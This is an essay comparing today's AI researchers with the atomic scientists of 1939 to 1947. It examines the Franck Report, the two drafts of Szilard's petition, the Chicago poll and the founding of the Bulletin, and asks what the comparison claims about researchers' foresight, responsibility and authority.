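# AI researchers casting themselves as atomic scientists

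## What AI researchers claim when they compare themselves to the atomic scientists

Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence compare themselves to the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then warned the world about it. They see themselves as the physicists' successors, with similar power, similar guilt and a similar duty to speak up. This atomic-scientist self-image is one form of the nuclear analogy, the broader comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that politicians, journalists and policy analysts also use.

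### The bomb, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, understood that one splitting atom might set off its neighbours in a chain reaction, and that a chain reaction might make a bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Franklin Roosevelt, pointing to signs of German interest in uranium and asking the government to support research. Roosevelt at first set up only a small advisory committee, and British results did much to convince Washington in 1941, so Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* overstates the letter's role by crediting it with setting off the American bomb programme. The British work grew out of a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham. As Tallarita (2026) recounts in *Why would anyone build it?*,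 they doubted that Britain could use such a weapon without killing large numbers of civilians, but argued for having one as a counter-threat because Germany might be building its own. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), a blog post about Richard Rhodes's history of the project, quotes an April 1942 letter to Stalin in which the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov complained that sceptics thought uranium too good to be true.

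The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme led by the United States to build an atomic bomb, began in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction at the project's Chicago laboratory that December. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb, and J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed and assembled the weapons. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready. That summer a group of Chicago scientists used the Franck Report and the Szilard petition to ask the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning or conditions. The project exploded its first device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in the Trinity test. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. After the war, project veterans campaigned for civilian and international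 control of atomic energy, and some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

In 1939 Szilard asked Roosevelt to take up atomic research, and in 1945 he asked Truman to hold back the bomb. Anyone who claims to be like Szilard can therefore mean that they are calling for a technology to be developed, for it to be restrained, or both.

### The people and documents on the AI side

In this comparison, the frontier labs correspond to Los Alamos. These are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. The worry that most often prompts the comparison is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

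Researchers express that worry in warning statements and AI scenarios. A warning statement is a public letter, petition or declaration, usually a page or less, in which AI researchers warn about the technology they work on and ask for something to be done. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). An AI scenario is a narrative of how advanced AI might develop, written to inform forecasts or policy. It has room for characters, dates and turning points.

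### Technologies, institutions and people

People who mention the atomic bomb when discussing AI may be comparing the technologies, the institutions around them, or the people who build them. These comparisons are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

AI researchers who cast themselves as atomic scientists are comparing people, including what the makers of each technology knew, what they could have done and what they owed everyone else. Other comparisons are between the technologies, and concern what they can do, how they spread and who can get them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made such a comparison in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a Bloomberg programme transcribed by Cockatoo, when he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A third kind compares the institutions that build or govern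 the technology. It includes proposals for a new Manhattan Project and for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

A researcher can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another, as Amodei does. In the same programme he observed that governments built or originated every earlier powerful technology, including nuclear weapons, but private companies built AI, and he called the result "a dangerous and unstable situation". He thinks the chips resemble weapons but the institutions around them look nothing like those of 1942. Researchers at frontier labs also work for companies with investors and customers, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos worked for a government at war.

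*AI researchers' challenges*, a blog post written after the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, criticizes the pressure on leading labs to compare themselves to the Manhattan Project. Its objections fall under all three headings. The technologies differ in that the physicists had a clear target, while AI developers have no agreed end point. Inspectors can detect radioactive material, but a large AI training run looks much like ordinary computing, which matters for any institution that would have to check compliance. Finally, many on the Manhattan Project believed they had to succeed or die, whereas many AI researchers push for success although they think it may hurt them. Only this last objection concerns the researchers' self-image, and it is serious because it is about their motives.

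Problems arise when a writer switches from one comparison to another without saying so. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, discusses Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Torenberg imagines Oppenheimer as the head of a private weapons company that has two working bombs in mid-1945. The company offers President Truman either a public demonstration in an uninhabited area or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated places, and keeps an unrestricted arsenal for itself. Torenberg argues that if AI is what Anthropic believes it to be, this is the world we live in, and the government should not have less access to the weapon than Oppenheimer and his friends.

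Much of the thought experiment's force comes from its use of bombs. Two finished weapons in a warehouse have one buyer and one use, whereas an AI model has millions of users and many uses, most of them peaceful. A company that sets conditions on some of those uses is in a less outlandish position than the imaginary arms dealer, so a reader who rejects Torenberg's comparison of the technologies need not accept his verdict on the people.

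### An official and a chief executive

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, pairs his remark with a recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its 2024 annual report, the commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Officials who talk this way want an urgent, publicly funded programme to beat a rival. They make no claim about their own consciences, and someone could agree with them without having an opinion on whether the physicists of 1945 behaved well.

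According to the published summary of his Bloomberg interview, Amodei identified with Szilard and not with Oppenheimer. He seems to have been answering a question, because in the longer version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the interviewer asks whether he sees parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. Still, by choosing Szilard he made a claim about his own role, which needs a different kind of support than Wright's slogan does. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep fission results secret, lobbied for the bomb and then petitioned for limits on its use, while Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that made it. Amodei's job, running a company that trains frontier models, is closer to Oppenheimer's. The comparison to Szilard has to rest on Amodei's public warnings and on acts of restraint, such as Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from general release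 because of the model's hacking ability.

### What scholars have studied

Scholars have written a good deal about the nuclear analogy and rather little about the people in it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history or policy to derive lessons for AI governance. She found 43 and sorted them into four problem areas:

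- The early development of a transformative technology. These works look at the years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control, including the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority.
- International security. Here the subjects are races and deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back because rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure.
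- International institutions and agreements. Much of this work asks whether an "IAEA for AI" could function and whether inspectors could track chips as they track uranium.
- Domestic safety regulation. These authors borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations on safety cases, liability and the reporting of incidents.

Of the 43 works, one is mainly about a scientist. Katja Grace's 2015 study examines Szilard's efforts to head off the danger of the atomic bomb before it existed. Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, although his campaign for secrecy probably contributed to later censorship arrangements and made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to. Hatz names two other works, one by Zaidi and Dafoe and one by Hendrycks and his co-authors, that appeal to scientists' early warnings. Toby Ord's study of the bomb's development also covers the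 wartime laboratories, but Hatz cites it mainly for its lesson about leaks: Soviet spies got past even Los Alamos's security, so a lab that plans to do its safety research in secret at the last minute should expect rivals close behind.

The number is small partly because of how Hatz selected works. She left out those that make no recommendations for AI governance or for reducing AI risk, and a study of how AI researchers see themselves might well make none. She also finds that the field is shifting its attention from the 1940s to the later decades of treaties and inspectors. So we can't assume that this literature has tested the self-image along with the rest of the analogy.

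Hatz's defence of the analogy also doesn't carry over easily to researchers who compare themselves to the atomic scientists. Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. She replies that even without close similarity, the comparison can supply concepts, show what will probably fail, and make bold proposals thinkable. This seems right for policy, because if the IAEA model would not work for software, policymakers can learn from the difference. But a researcher who claims Szilard's standing is relying on the similarity. Without it, the researcher's opinion may still be very good, but the comparison gives it no extra authority.

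### Four claims in one picture

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, describes most of the self-image in one paragraph near the start of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimates that only a few hundred people can see what is coming, and that most of them work at the AI labs or live in San Francisco. He says that others called them crazy but the trend lines proved them right, and that they are also the ones building the technology. In his view, they may turn out to be "an odd footnote in history" or be remembered "like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller".

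AI researchers who compare themselves to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller are joining an odd trio. Szilard petitioned for limits on the bomb, Oppenheimer discouraged the petition at Los Alamos, and Teller went on to champion the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. All three were historically important, but together their examples don't show how their successors ought to behave. The comparison involves four claims: that the researchers see the danger first, that their work is decisive, that they are responsible for what follows, and that their warning deserves special authority. A person can hold any of these without the others.

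The history of atomic physics complicates the claim that insiders see the danger first. Tallarita cites the chemist Frederick Soddy, who told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in matter could destroy the earth, though he then thought it unlikely to happen. Szilard stood apart in 1939 because he treated the possibility as a practical problem. Worry about AI has also spread well beyond a few hundred people. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers cited by Fortune, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Insiders have a stronger claim to early knowledge of particular systems, since they see what a model can do months before anyone outside.

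"Decisive" can mean that the technology would not exist without these people, or that it would turn out worse without them. The physicists often denied the first, stronger claim. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable and that some country would build it. Amodei makes the weaker claim. He puts the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 percent and argues that Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it. An Anthropic employee in the Bloomberg programme claimed even less, calling AI a force "far bigger than we are" that the company might help go "a little bit better". Saying that nobody can stop a technology is in some tension with saying that one's own work on it will settle the outcome. Both can be true only if the builders can change how the technology arrives, which has to be shown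 case by case.

Commentators draw opposite lessons about responsibility from the atomic scientists. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency", and therefore a deep moral and political responsibility. Posner describes scientists who felt impotent because they lacked the authority to impose limits. If Posner is right, they felt more guilt than their power warranted. Truman makes roughly that point in a scene from *Oppenheimer* that Torenberg retells. When Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands, Truman answers that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki care who dropped the bomb.

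The heads of frontier labs cannot give the same answer. Gibbons compares Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, since each can decide to release a model that other people may later use to do great harm. The physicists who built the bomb did not decide to use it in 1945, but a lab executive can both build a model and decide to release it, which gives him more to answer for than Szilard had. An ordinary engineer at the lab is closer to the physicists' position.

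The claim to special authority was tested publicly in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A second article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted by Osterhout (2026) in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, said he was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". In his own post, Coxon counted three years of research on training models across both companies. Both men argued as if the length of his experience settled how far to believe him. Three years inside the labs makes him a good source on how they train models and how carefully they behave, but a much weaker one on whether superintelligence would end in catastrophe, which no one has observed, or on what governments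 should do.

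## What the atomic scientists wrote and founded, 1945 to 1947

In the spring of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had less to do than the rest of the Manhattan Project. It had worked mainly on producing the material for the bomb's core, and by June that work had slowed while Los Alamos raced to finish the weapon (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Chicago scientists had time to think about the future, and Germany's defeat gave them a new reason to, because many of them had joined the project for fear of a German bomb. Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, later recalled that "it was not clear what we were working for".

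Szilard first tried to reach President Roosevelt privately. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction, although secrecy rules kept Szilard from telling Einstein what worried him, and Eleanor Roosevelt agreed to see Szilard on 8 May. In his memorandum, Szilard warned of an atomic arms race with Russia, suggested delaying the bomb's use and asked for a cabinet-level committee to hear scientists' views. He expected Arthur Compton, his laboratory's director, to scold him, but Compton said he hoped the president would read the memorandum. Minutes later, Compton's assistant came in and said that Roosevelt had died. Szilard knew nobody who could reach Harry Truman, so he looked for a colleague from Kansas City, Truman's part of the country. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House, where Truman's appointments secretary sent him on to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state.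 According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman.

Meanwhile the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded on 1 June that the United States should drop the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed his Chicago staff the next day, and a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, began work. Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, recounts that Franck had let himself be recruited into Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War. He traces Franck's sense of scientists' responsibility partly to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who in 1944 had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to Stalin about the bomb.

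The other members were Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. Before Szilard read them, the early drafts dealt almost entirely with the control of atomic energy after the war.

### The Franck Report

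In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues began by saying that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national or international policy. But five years of secret work had made them a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger while the rest of mankind did not, and they thought this obliged them to offer suggestions. This modest claim depended on a secret that they expected to last only a few more years.

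The committee then asked how the United States might protect itself from atomic attack without an international agreement, and found no good way. Secrecy would fail because the basic facts of fission were common knowledge. British scientists knew almost everything the Americans did, French physicists could catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the implications by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Project scientists would also scatter to universities after the war and keep working on related problems. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium either. The largest known deposits were in friendly hands, but the committee thought Russia, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, was too unlikely to lack large reserves of its own for the United States to count on it.

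The remaining option was to build more and bigger bombs than anyone else. The committee accepted that American industry could do this but denied that it would make the country safe. An attacker could hide bombs in every major American city and set them off at once, and a rival who expected to lose a long race might be more tempted to strike early. The only physical protection the committee could think of was to break up the cities. It estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more, so the United States would have to spread out its factories and people until no area of that size was worth attacking. The members knew this was drastic and included it to show what the alternative to an agreement would look like.

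The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten years to draw level.

The committee believed that every great power would dread atomic war and that only mistrust could prevent an agreement, so it mattered a great deal how the world first learned of the bomb. A surprise attack on Japan might not end the war, because the first bombs would be small and ordinary air raids had already burned the country's main cities. It would also make it very hard for other countries to trust the United States when it proposed abolishing a weapon it had built in secret and used without warning. The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United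 Nations, a name that in June 1945 still meant the wartime allies as well as the organisation they were founding.

The committee wrote that after the demonstration, the weapon "could be used against Japan" if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or at least to evacuate a certain region. This is conditional dissent, meaning opposition to using a weapon unless stated conditions are met.

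For readers who thought international control hopeless, the Franck Report gave different advice, about how to stay ahead in an arms race. People who remember the report as a plea of conscience tend to forget this part. The committee saw even less reason in this case to use the bomb soon, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", and also doubted that a demonstration was wise. If a race was coming anyway, the United States should delay its start. New production methods promised a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and in the meantime rivals would have to work without knowing that a bomb was possible. But the committee thought waiting might be a mistake if Congress would not pay for further research without a demonstration, since leaks could prompt other countries to start work while American work stood still.

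The committee also answered two objections. The first was that it was strange for scientists to start a weapons project and then balk at using the weapon. The committee replied that they had started it because they feared Germany. The second was that the public would want a return on its money. The committee replied that the United States had stockpiled poison gas and, with the public's support, not used it. In a short final part on international control, the committee proposed rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound mined, and insisted that no treaty would work without inspection.

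Some of these forecasts were very good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But the Chicago scientists greatly underestimated the power of their own weapon. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, and the Trinity test produced roughly that five weeks later. This weakens their argument that the first bombs would be too feeble to affect Japan's decision, though historians still disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed to the surrender.

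They were also mistaken about when the race would start. Von Hippel points out that Stalin had begun a programme in 1943 because of intelligence about the American and British one. Hiroshima led him to give it top priority. Keeping quiet for five years would have gained the United States less than the committee hoped, because the Soviet leaders already knew about the programme. The argument for a demonstration holds up better because it was about trust, and a government that had learned of the bomb through its spies had all the more reason to notice that nobody had told it.

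### The scientific panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and he had to leave it with an assistant. Compton attached a critical note, writing that the committee had not considered the lives the bomb would probably save, or that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what the next one would be like. His second point implied that an attack would be the most convincing demonstration.

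The Interim Committee asked its scientific panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence about the alternatives to bombing. On 16 June Oppenheimer signed the panel's two-page reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel reported that their colleagues were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once. The panel felt closer to the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

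The panel judged a demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender, while the Chicago scientists on the Franck committee had proposed one mainly to make an international agreement possible. Von Hippel blames this difference on the way the Interim Committee put the question, which left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a secret decision and a surprise attack. That criticism is fair, but the panel did consider the Soviet Union. Its first recommendation was to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask for their suggestions on how to cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel about military use but accepted only part of its advice on the Soviet Union. It concluded that Truman should mention at the Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon, according to a government history published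 by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

The panel closed with a disclaimer much like the one in the Franck Report, saying that its members, as scientists, had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. Within a week, two groups of eminent physicists and chemists had given the government opposite advice on the decision, and both had said that their science gave them no authority over it.

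In Chicago, Franck's committee heard nothing. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded them.

### The two drafts of Szilard's petition

On 3 July, Szilard began circulating *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945) at Chicago, and the next day he sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his covering letter, he told them that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He did not expect it to change much, but he wanted a large number of scientists on record. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their government's crimes, even though protesting would have put those Germans' lives at risk. Project scientists, he argued, risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

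Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed the first draft, but Szilard did not submit it to the president. He rewrote it to win more support and dated the new version 17 July, the day after the Trinity test.

The drafts open almost identically, granting that the United States must end the war quickly and that atomic bombs might be an effective way to do it. In the second, Szilard replaced "the destruction of Japanese cities by means of atomic bombs" with "attacks by atomic bombs". He also cut a sentence calling the bombs primarily a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities", and a paragraph on the growing ruthlessness of the war. In that paragraph he had compared American air raids on Japan with German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier. He replaced these passages with two paragraphs closer to the Franck Report. In them he argued that if rival powers came to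 hold these weapons without any control, every American city would be in danger of sudden annihilation, and that the United States had an "obligation of restraint" because it was ahead.

The drafts also differ on what might follow if Japan refused to surrender. In the first, the United States might have to re-examine its position, while in the second it might, in certain circumstances, "find itself forced to resort to the use of atomic bombs".

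The biggest change is in the request. In the first draft, Szilard asked Truman to forbid any use of atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". That draft mentions surrender terms in an earlier paragraph, but not in the request. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and his co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Neither version proposed a demonstration, though people often attribute that idea to Szilard's petition.

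Szilard and 69 others signed the final version of the petition at Chicago. They included the physicist Eugene Wigner and the laboratory's assistant director, Walter Bartky, but many of the rest were junior chemists and research assistants. Only Szilard and Nickson signed from the seven-member Franck committee. Franck and Rabinowitch did not sign because they believed the petition would undercut their report.

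Other totals circulate, for reasons the historian Peter Kirstein explains in his 2001 article *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, also known as "False Dissenters". There was no master copy, and the names were spread over nine sheets with between two and fourteen on each. Szilard himself gave the total as 67 at least four times in 1945. Writers who leave him out get 69, and those who get about 155 have added the Oak Ridge petitions, on which Kirstein counted 87 names. The first draft adds to the confusion because it had 59 signatures, which Szilard later remembered as about 53.

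At Oak Ridge, 18 scientists backed Szilard's first draft but replaced its final paragraph. They wanted the United States to convincingly warn Japan that a new weapon would be used if it refused to surrender, which was more than Szilard had asked for. Two others there, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition accusing Szilard of endangering the project's security. They predicted that future generations would see the bomb as an ordinary weapon. The petition never circulated at Los Alamos. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business getting involved in that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it.

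### What Chicago scientists told the pollster

Compton also wanted to know what the rest of his staff thought, so he asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, to hold a secret ballot. Secrecy rules kept the question vague about the bomb. It asked which of five procedures came closest to the respondent's own choice for using "any new weapons that may develop" against Japan, as quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*. Section chiefs showed the question to some of their people, who each put a number in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes.

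| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing about a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
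| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 250 scientists worked under Daniels, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), so a large minority did not vote. The ballot probably took place on 12 July, before anyone had seen an atomic explosion. One copy of Daniels's memorandum gives the date as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday.

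The poll's second option was ambiguous. A "military demonstration" could mean a strike on a naval base with few civilians nearby or the bombing of Hiroshima, and Kirstein notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing a range of targets. Supporters of an attack could therefore add the first two rows and claim 61 percent support at Chicago, while opponents could add rows two to four and claim that 83 percent favoured some kind of demonstration. The last two rows are less ambiguous. Only 19 people out of 150 wanted no military use of the bomb in that war, so a petition demanding this would have had a small following even at the most sceptical of the project's laboratories.

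### How the petition missed Truman

Compton had attached his objections to the Franck Report, sat on the panel that ruled out a demonstration, and ordered the poll. The petition went through him too, because General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, insisted that Szilard use official channels. On 19 July Szilard gave Compton six unsigned copies and one signed copy in a separate envelope, asking that only people authorised to open the president's mail see the names.

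Compton sent the papers to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, on 24 July. Nichols forwarded them to Groves on 25 July, the same day that the army issued its order to drop the bomb. Groves kept them until 1 August and then sent them to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed them. According to a later War Department note, the papers did not go to the White House because sending them would serve "no useful purpose", particularly as Truman was abroad. He had been away at Potsdam since early July. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also places Stimson in Europe then, but Kirstein places him back in Washington, which would make the delay harder to excuse. The United States bombed Hiroshima five days after Groves sent the petition on. Compton and Daniels later said it had reached the White House, but the Interim Committee's secretary, R. Gordon Arneson, said that Truman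 never saw it.

After the war, army officials drew up lists of the signers and marked each signer as "important" or "not important". Gene Dannen, a researcher who transcribed the petition from the National Archives, thinks they prepared the lists for retaliation. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, but he regards the lists as an early example of Cold War security excesses.

### Were they opponents of the bomb?

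Kirstein's main argument is that later writers misrepresented the scientists, who wanted to influence how the United States used the bomb and did not ask whether it should. He traces the mistake to Compton, who told Washington in June 1945 that the Franck committee wanted to outlaw any use of the bomb in war, without mentioning the committee's conditions. George Harrison, an aide to Stimson, repeated the error two weeks later. In the late 1980s, a history by William Sweet, a collection edited by Barton Bernstein and another edited by Jeffrey Porro and colleagues printed shortened versions of the Franck Report that left out the passages making its opposition conditional. Journalists and popular historians also described Szilard's petition as a demand that Truman not use the bomb at all.

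The documents support Kirstein on the central point. The conditional passage is in the Franck Report, and the original is more permissive than the version he quotes. He quotes the report as saying that the weapon "might perhaps be used" after a demonstration, but the committee wrote that it "could be used".

The softer wording seems to come from the edition that the public first read. When Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the report in January 1946, officials made him change it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, lists the changes. Some were technical, such as the removal of references to thorium, but others had no security purpose that he could see. The censors struck out the statement that the way the United States revealed the bomb was of "great, perhaps fateful importance". They also inked over a sentence in the original so heavily that Wellerstein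 needed the archive copy to read it. It said the committee feared that an early, unannounced attack "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", and he is unsure only of the word "nascent". The army did not remove the conditions for using the bomb. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), an online text that matches the censored edition in most respects, still has the passage on using it with United Nations approval, so whoever cut that passage did so later.

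The habit Kirstein complains of has continued. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's online text of *The Franck Report* (1945) contains only the summary, and its introduction describes the scientists as "arguing against the use of the bomb". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kutchesfahani (2020) wrote that they "advised against an attack on Japan", but the committee had advised against an "early, unannounced attack".

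The people who shortened the report are not entirely to blame, though. The Franck committee wrote the summary itself and left out the conditions that the scientists thought would justify bombing Japan. It did include the point that the government could consult public opinion at home and abroad before deciding whether to do so. Shortened reprints also can't explain the first misreadings, since Compton had the whole report.

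Kirstein is less convincing about Szilard's first draft. He writes that no reference to "no use" ever appeared in a Szilard petition, and he treats the two drafts as much the same in substance. But the first draft ends by asking Truman not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war, and attaches no condition to that request. Compton exaggerated when he called this an outright rejection, because an earlier paragraph leaves open the possibility of using the bomb, but he did not invent the claim. Szilard's covering letter, which called for opposition on moral grounds, would have given any reader the same impression.

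Anyone who held to the Franck Report had to oppose the attack on Hiroshima as it happened, which counts against Kirstein's other conclusion, that the scientists only modestly questioned the government's policy. The Franck committee wanted a public demonstration, the approval of the United Nations and the support of an American public that had never heard of the bomb. By August 1945 the government had met none of these conditions, and it could not have met them in secret.

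The final Szilard petition set weaker conditions. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese government did not accept them. A signer could object that the terms were not "in detail", since the declaration did not mention the emperor's future or the atomic bomb, but another could have decided in good faith that Truman had done what they asked. According to Kirstein, Szilard told Compton that the 70 signers disagreed considerably, and that some even favoured early use because a delay might look like concealment and cause distrust abroad.

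### The scientists' movement and the Bulletin

Hiroshima ended the secrecy that had kept these arguments inside the project. Most of the project's scientists had supported the bombing at first. They reacted "first with elation and then with remorse", according to the historian Donald Strickland, whom Daniel Garisto quotes in an article for the American Physical Society. A bill about their own profession brought them into politics as a group.

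The War Department drafted the May–Johnson bill, and its sponsors introduced it in Congress on 3 October 1945. It would have put all atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian members, with up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. Younger scientists feared that even university research would fall under military rules. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four members of the scientific panel, again sided with the government and signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. The dispute therefore divided the project's scientists partly by age and rank.

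The Manhattan Project had gathered thousands of younger scientists at a few sites, where they got to know one another, which enabled them to organise. Those in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, those at Oak Ridge telephoned New York, and by the end of October scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Within a month they had opened an office with volunteer staff and formed a national body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Politicians and reporters were keen to meet them.

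According to Alice Kimball Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement, the atomic scientists stressed that the United States could not keep a monopoly of the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Their slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" The first two parts had already appeared in the classified Franck Report of June 1945.

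The campaign worked quickly. Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that kept atomic energy under civilian control and supported the spread of scientific information. After many amendments, it became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, the scientists' clearest victory.

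The scientists did much worse on secrecy. News of a spy ring in February 1946 hardened opinion in Congress, and the final Act included a sweeping category of secrets called "restricted data". As Wellerstein recounts in *Restricted Data* (2013), the House required the FBI to investigate every employee with access to such data and raised the penalty for misuse or espionage to death or life imprisonment, whereas the bill the scientists had fought threatened ten years. Civilian control was also weaker than it looked. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* describes how a Military Liaison Committee, which the law required, came to dominate weapons policy. International control, the movement's largest aim, failed with the Baruch Plan.

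Rabinowitch put most of his effort into publishing. The Chicago scientists had formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago in September 1945, with the physicist John Simpson as first chairman. In October Simpson and Rabinowitch argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public. In December Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started a newsletter, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago*, which soon dropped "of Chicago" from its name. The *Bulletin* printed the censored Franck Report in May 1946, while Congress was still debating McMahon's bill, which showed that scientists had thought about the politics of the bomb before the government used it. Slaney (2012), in *Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that Rabinowitch also wanted the *Bulletin* to keep scientists on both sides of the Cold War in contact.

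In June 1947 the newsletter became a magazine. For its cover, the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband Alexander had signed Szilard's petition, drew the Doomsday Clock, a clock face with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. At first the clock was only a design, but when the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, Rabinowitch moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. The Bulletin has used them ever since to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe.

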